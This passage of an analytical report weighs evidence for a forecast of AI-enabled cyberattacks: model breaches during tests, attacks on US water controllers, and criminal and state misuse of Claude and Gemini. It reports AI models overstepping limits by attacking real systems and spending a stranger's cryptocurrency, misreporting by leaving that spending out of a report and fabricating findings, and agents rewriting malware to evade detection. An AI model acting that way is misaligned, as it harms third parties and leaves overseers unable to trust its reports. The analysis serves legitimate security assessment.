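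Two employees had also warned executives, months before the breach, that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible. The New York Times reported this in September, and Marcus (2026) quotes the report in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

The breach was arguably not a leap in capability. In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Barry (2026) argued that benchmarks and expert assessments had already given reason to expect that frontier models could carry out this kind of attack.

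OpenAI argues that a skill shown on a test range is only theoretical until it works on a real target. In its first statement on the breach, OpenAI (2026) pointed to AISI's results with GPT-5.6 Sol and concluded that these abilities "do apply in real-world settings". It added that the models had found new ways into real systems without seeing their source code. Platformer complained in *A big week for AI denialism* that few people seemed ready to accept the implications, and noted that AI safety experts took the breach as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the "Critical" level.

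Some distrust of OpenAI's account is reasonable, because the company looks better if the incident was "unprecedented" than if it was a badly supervised test. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins called the company's statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. When the statement came out, OpenAI's chief executive was in Washington to argue for a quick release of the company's latest model.

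Still, poor isolation explains only why the attack happened, not why it worked on Hugging Face, a separate company with its own defenses. Why it worked matters more for a forecast about attackers, since they have no test environment to escape from. Barry's argument doesn't weaken the forecast either. If the benchmarks gave reason to expect this breach, they are of some use in predicting what models can do outside the laboratory, and benchmark scores were still rising fast.

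It is less clear how attackers would first use such models. Frank Teruel of the fraud-prevention company Arkose Labs told Axios that hackers would probably spend the next few months using agents to make their existing operations cheaper and faster, rather than trying new techniques. If Teruel is right, attacks could become far more widespread well before they become more sophisticated.

### Other models that attacked real systems

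OpenAI expected in July that incidents like this one would become more common. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during hacking exercises. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which this happened. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open.

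In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company database that held several hundred rows of real data and carried on after recognizing that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in the hour or so it was available. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

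These cases are better evidence about the spread of attacks than the Hugging Face breach is. Each run involved a single agent rather than a collective, and Claude got in with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Organizations with small security budgets, which OpenAI wants to help, are especially likely to have such weaknesses. Anthropic had reached two of the three victims when it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion. If that is typical, the statistics used to check OpenAI's forecast will omit many AI-enabled attacks.

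Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but retracted this in a later assessment. It concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and had been reckless in pursuing their task. In a simulated rerun, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models still did so about 30% of the time. A model that so readily accepts a real target as part of an exercise could help a criminal who describes his attack as an exercise.

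The assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

Poor isolation doesn't explain every case. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test that deliberately gave it internet access. OpenAI described two unsanctioned actions that GPT-5.6 Sol took, also during AISI's tests, while looking for a way into a simulated network.

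OpenAI published more cases involving its own models after the September warning. *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training* (Kovacs, 2026), published on 17 September, covered six reports, including cases of models using other people's leaked access keys and getting around network limits. Nine days later, SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026) reported that agents had interacted with several government sites in unexpected ways and that OpenAI was still reviewing what its agents had done online.

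The October disclosure was more worrying because the models involved had ordinary tasks, while those in the Hugging Face and Claude incidents were working on hacking exercises. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* that models that were supposed to look up public data instead broke into the live systems and took records that were not public. Another model had no funds for a coding task, so it spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report.

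The many disclosures over three months are weak evidence of a surge in incidents, because the earliest Claude incident predates the Hugging Face breach by about six months and Anthropic found it only because it had started looking. It is also unclear whether accidents should count towards OpenAI's forecast, which mentions "AI-enabled cyber attacks" but doesn't require them to be intentional. If accidents do count, AI companies could prevent some of the predicted attacks by isolating and monitoring their own tests.

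## The attacks on American water systems and Siemens controllers

Unlike the people involved in the accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, the hackers who attacked American water utilities in July 2026 wanted to cause harm. OpenAI referred to the attacks in its September announcement, but they are weak evidence for its forecast because the federal notices about them do not mention AI.

Axios's report on the August letter mentioned an AI-generated script that almost certainly comes from a separate warning. On 19 August, five US agencies reported that hackers were using such scripts to prepare attacks on controllers made by the German company Siemens. News reports often merged the two events. Sabin (2026), in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, wrote for Axios that the script was aimed at a device that had "played a key role" in the water attacks. This is true of programmable logic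 controllers (PLCs) in general, but as far as the FBI knew on 30 July, the water attackers had hit only controllers made by Rockwell Automation, an American company.

| | Water attacks | Siemens activity |
|---|---|---|
| Federal warning | 30 July 2026 | 19 August 2026 |
| Controllers | Rockwell | Siemens S7 |
| Industries | Water and wastewater | Six, including energy, water and manufacturing |
| What the hackers did | Locked operators out of their controllers | Looked for exposed controllers and developed tools to attack them |
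| Published effects | Pressure loss, flooding, boil-water notices | None |
| AI in the federal account | No mention | Scripts written with AI |

### The July attacks

The main official account of the water attacks is *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), by the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates drinking water. Utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI since 27 July. The attackers connected to controllers exposed to the internet and changed the controllers' network addresses and passwords. Operators could then no longer monitor the attached equipment, and some could not run it either. At least one organization also found that someone had altered its control programs at several sites.

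The damage depended partly on what each controller did and whether staff could switch to manual operation. Utilities that used the controllers only for monitoring could no longer monitor their equipment, while those that used them to run equipment could lose control of it. Utilities reported flooding and loss of pressure. Loss of pressure is a health risk because it can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes.

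On the same day, CISA (2026), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, reported a "significant increase" in hackers targeting PLCs in the water sector. The attacks had led to boil-water notices and prolonged manual operation. CISA warned that utilities of all sizes were targets, including those with mature security, because contractors sometimes install cellular modems without recording them.

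None of this required AI, because an attacker who finds a controller without a password doesn't need an exploit. The FBI and EPA also suggested that such attacks could multiply because outside contractors had set up several victims' networks in similar ways. A method that worked on one customer's network could work on another's.

The notices don't mention AI, and they give no reason to count these attacks among the AI-enabled ones that OpenAI's forecast is about. The attackers may still have used it. The FBI and EPA published their notice three days after the first incidents, and an attacker can get help from a chatbot without leaving any trace on the victim's equipment.

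### How many systems, and how much damage

In late August CISA gave the first federal figure, reporting that it had observed "malicious cyber activity targeting over 100 internet-exposed systems" in the water sector during July, as quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*. Headlines soon used broader wording. The headline of CPO Magazine's *CISA* described over 100 water systems as "affected" by the attack rather than targeted, and SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA* counted utilities rather than internet-exposed systems.

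Both changes matter because a system can be a target without being compromised, and one utility may own several exposed systems. CISA's count also covers all of July, while the FBI and EPA were describing reports since the 27th, so combining the two would not give a success rate.

At least dozens of attacks probably succeeded. *CISA warns hackers are increasingly targeting US water systems after Minnesota attack* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a coordinated intrusion had knocked out controllers at more than 30 water systems in Minnesota alone. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) said that dozens of utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions by early August.

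The United States has about 152,000 public water systems, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. If each target was a separate water system, CISA's count would equal about one in 1,500 of them. The rate would be higher among utilities with exposed controllers, since many of the other systems presumably have nothing for such an attacker to find.

Sources disagree about how serious the effects were. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reported that, according to CISA, none of the attacks had caused significant disruption, and concluded that they were "largely reconnaissance-and-access attempts". That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the flooding and loss of pressure that utilities reported to the FBI, or with the boil-water notices in CISA's own July bulletin. Cybersecurity Dive reported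 that some operators had briefly suspended water service or dealt with sewage floods.

CISA's two statements are compatible if "significant" means something larger, such as a city going without water for days. On that reading, the attacks caused trouble in some towns but little for the country as a whole. Sabin similarly described the disruptions as limited and the boil-water advisories as precautionary. In terms of the formula from Murray and colleagues, the number of attacks rose sharply, but the harm per successful attack was small.

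### Who was behind them

Most accounts point to Iran, with varying confidence. Shortly before the July attacks, US agencies updated a joint advisory, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), in which they blamed Iranian-affiliated hackers for earlier attacks on controllers in the water, energy and local government sectors. The advisory made Iran an obvious suspect in the July attacks, but it does not attribute them to Iran, because it was updated before they happened.

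DiMolfetta (2026) obtained an industry memo that mentioned Iran but presented no direct evidence that it was behind the Minnesota attacks (*CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*). Unnamed sources told CBS News that officials suspected Iran-backed hackers (*At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*). *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026), an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, called the attacks Iranian without qualification and "months in the making". In late August the federal government had still not attributed the campaign, according to a Register report quoted in Slashdot's *More Than 100 Water Systems Were Hit In July Cyberattacks* (2026).

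The most detailed findings since September come from Unit 42, the threat research team at the security firm Palo Alto Networks. On 30 November, it published *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), a study of attacks on exposed industrial controllers. US agencies have tied the CyberAv3ngers group to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) identified the group as responsible for the earlier attacks on American water utilities.

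The attribution to Iran is therefore probably right, though private researchers have made it more firmly than the government has in its public statements about July.

Unit 42's findings fit patient human work better than a sudden gain from AI. According to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), the group spent 18 months building up and rotating more than 65 rented servers with commercial engineering software. It had rented some of them more than two years before the government advisory that exposed the campaign, when no AI model could complete AISI's expert-level exercises. Unit 42 thinks the group probably connected to the controllers with standard engineering software and did not need custom malware.

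The group has still become more dangerous. In late 2023 it was known for defacing operators' screens with an ideological message. In its recent attacks it has altered control and safety logic and degraded alarms, which the researchers consider a serious physical danger. Attacks can evidently become more sophisticated for reasons largely unrelated to AI.

It is also unclear how much of this activity came after the forecast. Geller described a new campaign against water and energy companies in the United States and Britain. IntelFusions treated the same findings as background to attacks already under way. The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign Targeting U.S. and U.K. Water and Energy Systems* (2026) described a shift from one manufacturer's controllers to several. Only attacks that began after early September could count as evidence of an increase since OpenAI's announcement.

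The July attacks have more ordinary explanations than better AI. They came about five months into the Iran war, which gave Iranian hackers a motive. In May, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, also warned that hackers were increasingly capable of attacking water systems. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) attributed this to the growing number of connections between industrial equipment and devices on the internet.

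Sabin also cited a report in The Telegraph that Iran-backed hackers had caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant around the time the water attacks began. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, which sells security for industrial systems, had medium confidence that the same hackers were responsible for both. So little was known about the shutdown, including the type of plant, that it provides no evidence about AI.

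The July attacks come closer to supporting OpenAI's claim about spread than its other three claims, because they show how quickly attacks can multiply when many organizations share a simple weakness. But they do not show that *AI-enabled* attacks are spreading, and nothing links them to improving models. The technique was crude, so it does not support the claim about sophistication. The attacks are much better evidence that small utilities need help, whether or not attackers use AI.

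### The warning about Siemens controllers

AI does appear in the August advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (AA26-231A), published in 2026 by NSA, CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy (DOE) and EPA. The hackers were searching for internet-exposed Siemens controllers in the United States that ran outdated software or had weak protection. They were also using AI to write attack scripts, which they disguised as legitimate monitoring tools, and refining the scripts against particular models of controller. The agencies think the hackers were probably studying their targets in order to disrupt them later.

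The advisory is unclear about whether the hackers had already written to controllers. In one passage, the agencies list reading from and writing to controllers among the hackers' current activities, but in another they describe writing as something the hackers were preparing to do. The difference matters because writing to a controller in a working plant can change a physical process.

The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, summarized the activity as mainly reconnaissance, development and testing "rather than confirmed destructive attacks". This is probably the safest reading. Brian Proctor, chief executive of the industrial security company Frenos, was more worried. He told Greig that the activity was "the first half of an effects operation", meaning an operation to cause physical disruption, and that the second half would require few resources.

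The agencies said AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working attack scripts for industrial systems, and that it helped attackers try new routes quickly and adapt to defenses. Proctor agreed that AI had shortened the path from a published vulnerability to a working script for people who could not have written one themselves.

This is official support for the idea that AI is already helping people prepare attacks on infrastructure. But the agencies don't quantify "dramatically" or report how long the scripts took to write, how skilled the hackers were beforehand or how many installations they reached. They also don't explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts. A record of the hackers' conversations with a model would be strong evidence, much stronger than a guess based on the style of the code.

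The agencies do not name the hackers or the model. Without the model's name, outsiders cannot tell whether a company like OpenAI could have blocked the work or whether the hackers ran an open-weight model on their own machines. Several of the agencies referred Greig's questions to the White House and the NSA, which did not answer before publication. The agencies may have good intelligence reasons for withholding these details, but the public has seen little of the evidence behind their conclusion.

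The hackers weren't using newly discovered flaws either. *Active Threat Targeting Siemens S7 Series Programmable Logic Controllers*, a summary by the infrastructure consultancy 1898 & Co., notes that the advisory names no new vulnerability and focuses on a change in what attackers can do. The scripts drew on public information and freely available software. That software must have saved the hackers some work, which makes it harder to judge how much AI contributed.

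The July attackers may also have been behind the Siemens activity. The agencies called the Siemens activity "one subset of the wider threat landscape", and Greig reported that the July advisory on Iranian hackers had already covered Siemens controllers. But the Siemens activity involved custom scripts written with AI, while Unit 42 thinks CyberAv3ngers used standard engineering software. One group can use different tools at different times, but the mention of AI in an advisory three weeks later isn't enough to conclude that AI played a part in the water attacks.

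The advisory most strongly supports OpenAI's claim about cause, because the agencies describe AI directly reducing the work of preparing an attack. It partly supports the claim about spread, since more people can use scripts that require less skill, but there is no count of those people. A disguised, purpose-built tool is modestly more sophisticated than changing a password. However, the targets were poorly protected, and the agencies report no attack that a well-defended plant would have struggled to stop. Attackers were already using AI to prepare attacks before OpenAI published its forecast, but a single report cannot show how fast this use is growing.

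### What happened when researchers tried it

A controlled test gives a better idea of how much work AI saves. On 1 September, the security company Forescout published an experiment with a harder kind of attack, in which attackers make a controller run their own code. Its researchers already had a working exploit for one controller. They asked Anthropic's Claude to adapt it to a similar controller from the same manufacturer, and gave Claude a real device to work on. Unlike the models in ExploitGym, Claude did not have the source code.

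Claude succeeded, but it needed a lot of help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got no further than crashing the device. The researchers switched to Claude Opus 4.6, steered it away from dead ends and supplied details it lacked. "The AI did not manage to construct the exploit entirely autonomously," Daniel dos Santos, who leads Forescout's research, told Cybersecurity Dive. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes of working time over several days and cost $535.74 in model fees.

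Once it had a working exploit, Claude took 12 minutes to produce two versions that made the controller send out harmless test signals. The researchers then asked it to build a program for controlling the device remotely, and Claude permanently ruined the controller in the attempt. An attacker who wanted quiet, lasting access would have lost it, though a saboteur might not mind.

Forescout concedes that its researcher could arguably have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI. This can be consistent with the agencies' use of "dramatically", because AI could save a beginner weeks on an easier task and still slow down an expert on a harder one. The Siemens scripts were the easier task because they communicated with controllers through freely available software, while Forescout's exploit depended on the inner workings of one particular device.

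The experiment also covered only one exploit on one target, and nobody attempted the same task without AI for comparison. Opus 4.6 was far from the best model for the job, as its low score in ExploitGym shows. A stronger model might have needed much less help, although most attackers could not have used one in September.

ITPro linked the test to the Siemens warning in its headline, *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*, but the controller in the test was not made by Siemens. The test does not show that the hackers in either American case used similar methods. Forescout expects attackers to prefer easier methods for now.

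It does offer some support for OpenAI's claim about cause, if models keep improving. Forescout argues that a human expert can adapt an exploit to other controllers, but each one takes additional work. If a model could do most of that work alone, each additional target would take attackers less effort. That would also make the claim about sophistication more plausible, because they could attack ordinary utilities with methods that were once worth the effort only for a few valuable targets.

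Another experiment found a clearer time saving. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes work with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, whose researchers used Claude to reproduce cyberattacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant in far less time than it would otherwise have taken. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its model is useful, and mistakes matter less on a simulated plant than on a real controller. But the result fits the idea that AI saves the most time on attacks that people already know how to carry out.

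### A water utility in Mexico

Investigators have documented AI's role much more fully in an intrusion in Mexico. In January 2026, an unidentified hacker broke into Monterrey's municipal water and drainage utility as part of a campaign against several Mexican government organizations. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that Gambit Security uncovered the campaign and brought in Dragos, a specialist in industrial systems, to assess the danger to the utility's control systems.

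Dragos found that the hacker had used AI tools extensively. According to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, Claude recognized, without being told, that one system was connected to the utility's operations and might be a critical target. Claude then looked for a way from the office network into the water infrastructure.

This may be the most useful thing AI did for the hacker. Someone who is good at breaking into office networks may know nothing about water treatment, and could overlook the one machine that gives access to the pumps. A model trained on the manuals can identify it. Dragos also found that the models had not created any new techniques for attacking industrial systems.

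The Monterrey case is better evidence than the Siemens advisory that AI is helping attackers, because the investigators identified the victim, the month and the model. It also gives weaker support to the claim that such attacks will spread, since the hacker could aim at an industrial target with less specialist knowledge. But it is one intrusion from eight months before OpenAI's announcement, so it cannot show whether such cases are becoming more common.

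### Old weaknesses, faster attacks

The experts who commented on the American cases mostly agreed with Dragos that AI makes existing weaknesses quicker and easier to exploit but is not fundamentally changing how hackers break in. In SecureWorld's report, Dana Simberkoff of AvePoint said, "AI increases the urgency, but the vulnerabilities were already there." Diana Kelley of Noma Security said AI was lowering the "time, cost, and expertise" needed to exploit existing weaknesses. Mueller told Sabin that attackers might once have had to obtain an industrial device, or study its technical manuals, before they could target it.

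Most of these people work for companies that sell security products or services, so they have a commercial reason to stress new dangers. Their view is more credible because they put so much weight on old problems, such as exposed controllers and default passwords. It also fits the July attacks, which did a fair amount of damage with no visible help from AI.

If the experts are right, OpenAI's claim about how widely attacks will spread is more plausible than its claim about how sophisticated they will be, at least for infrastructure in the short run. Many people would like to disrupt a water system but don't know how, and AI can supply some of that knowledge without inventing anything new. But AI does not put more controllers on the internet, which limits how far such attacks can spread. The agencies' main advice, to take controllers off the public internet, works against a script whether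 a person or a model wrote it.

The distinction between old and new weaknesses is less reassuring in the long run. Many industrial devices have published flaws that owners have ignored because exploiting them takes rare skills and a lot of patience. Forescout advises organizations not to leave such flaws unaddressed just because they are hard to exploit. If models make them easy to exploit, attackers will have many more ways in without needing any new flaws.

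## Criminals and governments that have used AI in attacks

The Monterrey break-in was one of many documented cases of attackers using AI before OpenAI published its forecast. Investigators know a good deal about individual attacks but very little about how many there are. This makes OpenAI's forecast of growth hard to test, because doing so requires knowing how common AI-enabled attacks were before September 2026 and how common they have been since.

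### A Chinese espionage campaign in 2025

The best-known case dates from mid-September 2025, a year before the warning, when Anthropic noticed that a group was using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into organizations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which Anthropic published that November, attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

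The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that "a handful" of the intrusions succeeded.

Human operators chose the targets. Claude then surveyed the networks, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. It worked on several targets at once and, at its busiest, made several requests a second. The operators stepped in mainly to approve riskier steps, such as starting an actual attack or choosing which data to take.

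Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical, or hands-on, work. It based the estimate on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity, but did not publish a calculation. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, with two to ten minutes of human work. In another, it spent two to six hours extracting a database, with five to twenty minutes of human work. People contributed at most about 14% of the working time in these examples, which roughly fits the estimate.

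The 80 to 90% figure measures how much of the work Claude did, not how well it did it. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. If they had to check everything carefully, Claude saved them less work than the figure suggests.

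According to Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun*, outside researchers questioned how effective the campaign was, given Claude's fabrications, and pointed to the low quality of AI-generated malware. Some experts also thought Anthropic should have explained more about how the operation worked and shared details that other defenders could use. In the newsletter *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, Uren (2026) described the attackers' approach as error-prone and noisy, though sometimes successful. Anthropic did not name the victims, which makes its account hard for outsiders to check.

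These are good reasons to doubt that the campaign was very successful, but not that it happened. Even a handful of break-ins at well-funded targets goes beyond anything seen on test ranges at the time. The group relied almost entirely on freely available hacking tools, so its techniques were not especially sophisticated. The way it organized them was new, and other groups could copy that. Just Security expected that criminals and other governments with enough resources could run similar campaigns, and that many probably already were.

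### What attackers mostly used AI for

Three larger pieces of research give a broader picture of the period before the warning, though none of them counted attacks. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a regular report by the company's threat intelligence group, described how attackers were using AI, with examples. In August the security company Bitdefender published a study, summarized by Uren, of one espionage group.

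| | Banned accounts | Spring case reports | Espionage malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | March 2025 to March 2026 | Mainly February to May 2026 | Published in August 2026 |
| What the researchers examined | 832 accounts | Notable cases | Seven families of malware from one group |
| Evidence | What users did on Claude | Investigations of break-ins, activity on Google's Gemini models and Google's own research | The malware itself |
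| Main blind spot | Attackers who used other models | Attacks that left no trace on Gemini and that Google did not otherwise come across | What the attackers asked a model to do |

The account study by Guru and colleagues is the closest thing to a baseline. It found that most of these users wanted help preparing attacks. Of the 832, 560 (67%) used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a network they had already broken into. The Chinese campaign was therefore very unusual. Until March 2026, the typical abuser in the sample used Claude to write code, and either broke into systems mostly by other means or never got that far. Google similarly found that attackers mostly used AI for research and troubleshooting, as other users do.

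Guru and colleagues also gave each account in the study a risk score from 0 to 100. The share with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

That rise in risk scores does not necessarily mean a rise in harm. The score adds together how threatening the user appears to be, how much the model contributed, and the damage the user did or could have done. Murray and colleagues instead multiply their factors, so an attacker who never attempts an attack contributes no expected harm. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that they would notice someone who had built working malware, even if there was no known victim. This is sensible for a company deciding whom to investigate, but it means the share of high scores can rise without any more break-ins.

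The sample is a bigger problem, because it contains only accounts that Anthropic caught and knew enough about to classify the user's methods. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase, and the improvement wouldn't have to be enormous to explain all of it. Suppose that a third of abusive accounts were medium-risk or higher throughout the year, and that Anthropic was at first equally likely to catch and document any abusive account. If it then became two and a half times as likely to do so for accounts that were medium-risk or higher as for the rest, the share of those accounts in the sample would rise from 33% to 56%.

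Guru and colleagues also concluded that the *number* of attackers using AI was growing, but their supporting figures are shares of the sample, which can't show whether the number grew.

Some independent evidence supports a change in behavior. In the second half of the year, users asked for less help with building malware and similar tools (down 12%) and with phishing (down 8.6%). They asked for more help with finding accounts inside a network (up 8.9%) and with extracting data automatically (up 6.2%), which both suggest that the user had already broken in. The changes are modest, and better detection could have affected them, but they point towards people using AI during attacks as well as beforehand.

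Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the study, notes that more sophisticated attackers may avoid Claude to escape monitoring, so the data probably understate what the best of them are doing. It also cites Verizon's finding that 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier. AI could have contributed to this increase by helping attackers turn published flaws into exploits faster. But the figure covers all breaches, whether or not attackers used AI to write their exploits, and the increase could have other causes.

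### Evidence of more sophisticated attacks

In the spring, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. Several prominent criminal groups had planned to use it against many victims at once. Google told the maker of the affected software about the flaw, and it thinks it may have prevented the attack. The exploit bypassed a second login check, so it only helped attackers who already had a valid password.

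Google was highly confident that a model had helped to find the flaw and exploit it, although it didn't think the model was Gemini. Its evidence was mainly the style of the code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. This is fairly convincing evidence that a model wrote the script, but much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code. Google also argued that models are good at spotting this kind of flaw, a mistake in the program's logic, and that conventional tools tend to miss it. That makes it more plausible that a model helped to find the flaw, but doesn't prove it.

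Bitdefender found similar evidence when it studied a group it calls SilkParasite, which spied on governments in Central Asia and which it linked to China with medium confidence. Five of the seven malware families were previously undocumented. According to Uren, Bitdefender found leftover test functions and placeholder encryption keys, both possible signs of AI-written code. Two of the programs were in different programming languages but had the same overall design, as if someone had given a model the same specification twice. Bitdefender conceded that this evidence was not conclusive.

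Uren still found SilkParasite the first compelling example of competent spies making AI part of their routine. The hackers behind the Chinese campaign of 2025 had let a model do the hacking and accepted that this made them easier to detect. SilkParasite apparently used AI for the laborious engineering that helps a group stay hidden, such as maintaining several different sets of malware so that the discovery of one doesn't expose the rest. Uren expected the group to recover relatively quickly from Bitdefender's report, which would once have set it back significantly.

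If this is right, some of the most important effects of AI would barely show up in a count of attacks. The same group could attack the same governments as often as before but be harder to get rid of.

### Cases published a week after the warning

On 10 September 2026, a week after OpenAI repeated its forecast, Anthropic published its largest collection of cases so far, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, before OpenAI's warning, so the cases are not early confirmation of the forecast.

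They do show how much had changed since the Chinese campaign. The table compares that campaign with three of the later ones, using Anthropic's figures.

| Attackers | Organizations targeted | Known break-ins or thefts |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group, 2025 | About 30 | "A handful" |
| Russian-speaking espionage group | More than 20 | Email from at least 8 organizations |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two students | About 50 | At least 3 |
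| One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 | At least 14 |

The hacktivist, meaning someone who hacks for a political cause, got into a third of the targets. That is a higher share than the state-sponsored group managed a year earlier, but the hacktivist's targets were European political parties, news media and think tanks, which are probably easier to break into than large technology companies. Some of the other totals also include organizations that the attackers only planned to attack or scanned from outside, so the shares aren't directly comparable. The more important difference is that the hacktivist was one person, who ran the campaign for a month using AI access that other people were paying for.

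Anthropic also described extortionists linked to ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for large data thefts. In one operation, they took about 34 hours to collect the digital tokens that log users in to the cloud accounts of more than 40 companies. AI agents did nearly all the work. Another criminal attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, repeating a method that had worked once and adapting it slightly each time.

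Anthropic explains these attacks in economic terms. The attackers used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment, but AI reduced the labor and skill each attack required. The potential payoff stayed about the same, so targets that had not been worth the effort became worthwhile. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* summarized this as AI making attacks cheaper rather than creating new kinds.

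This is probably the best argument in the record for OpenAI's claim that attacks will spread. In terms of Murray and colleagues' formula, AI lets each attacker make more attempts and more people become attackers. The argument also fits the cases well, since one person or a small group repeatedly did what would previously have taken a team.

There was also some evidence of greater sophistication. The Chinese-speaking group set agents to search around the clock for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. One of these efforts produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic doesn't say how many were real, but the group's own laboratory tests confirmed several unknown flaws in one major security product. Anthropic identified two students among several operators, and one of them had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive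 hacking. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* attributed the work to two Chinese undergraduates, which makes the operators sound like beginners.

The Russian-speaking group, which Anthropic linked to the espionage group Midnight Blizzard, used agents to monitor whether security products had detected its malware. If so, the agents modified the malware until it escaped detection again. This is a more automated version of what Uren worried about with SilkParasite. Defenders usually expect that identifying a piece of malware will slow the attacker down, but it may no longer do so.

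Anthropic chose these cases because they were the most notable and novel, and it warned that they "aren't typical misuse". It also cautioned that how autonomously the AI acts is separate from how much harm an attack does, since a human directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins. People still chose the targets and decided how to make money from what they stole.

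Anthropic found no hacking misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The attackers used the ordinary Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. This is mixed evidence for OpenAI's claim about cause. Attackers evidently did not need the best models for these attacks, so some of the growth could come from more people learning to use the models they already had. But if ordinary models were enough, better ones could make a considerable difference once attackers get them.

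### The record since September

Google published its next report, the September edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), on 8 September, five days after the warning. It also mostly covered past activity, and CyberInsider dates one of the intrusions in it to the second quarter of 2026. According to CyberInsider, the report described a criminal who used several agents to build and launch a large operation to steal login details in less than six hours. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, drew much the same lesson as Anthropic did the next day.

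Two later publications are more likely to include attacks from after the warning. Google and its incident response company, Mandiant, published *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) on 30 October. *ARTEX and Friends* gives advice on dealing with attackers who use ARTEX and similar programs, which let AI agents carry out the kind of break-in that companies normally commission to test their own security. In May, Google had described a suspected Chinese group using two such programs against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Google thought general advice was necessary by October, which suggests that such attacks had become more common, or at least that Google expected them to.

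On 16 November, Google said that Russian-speaking hackers had run the first fully automated AI cyberattack. Otto (2026) reported that they had used an AI system called exploit_agent. Google's researchers added that tools like this are fast but not stealthy, and leave many traces even when they succeed on their own.

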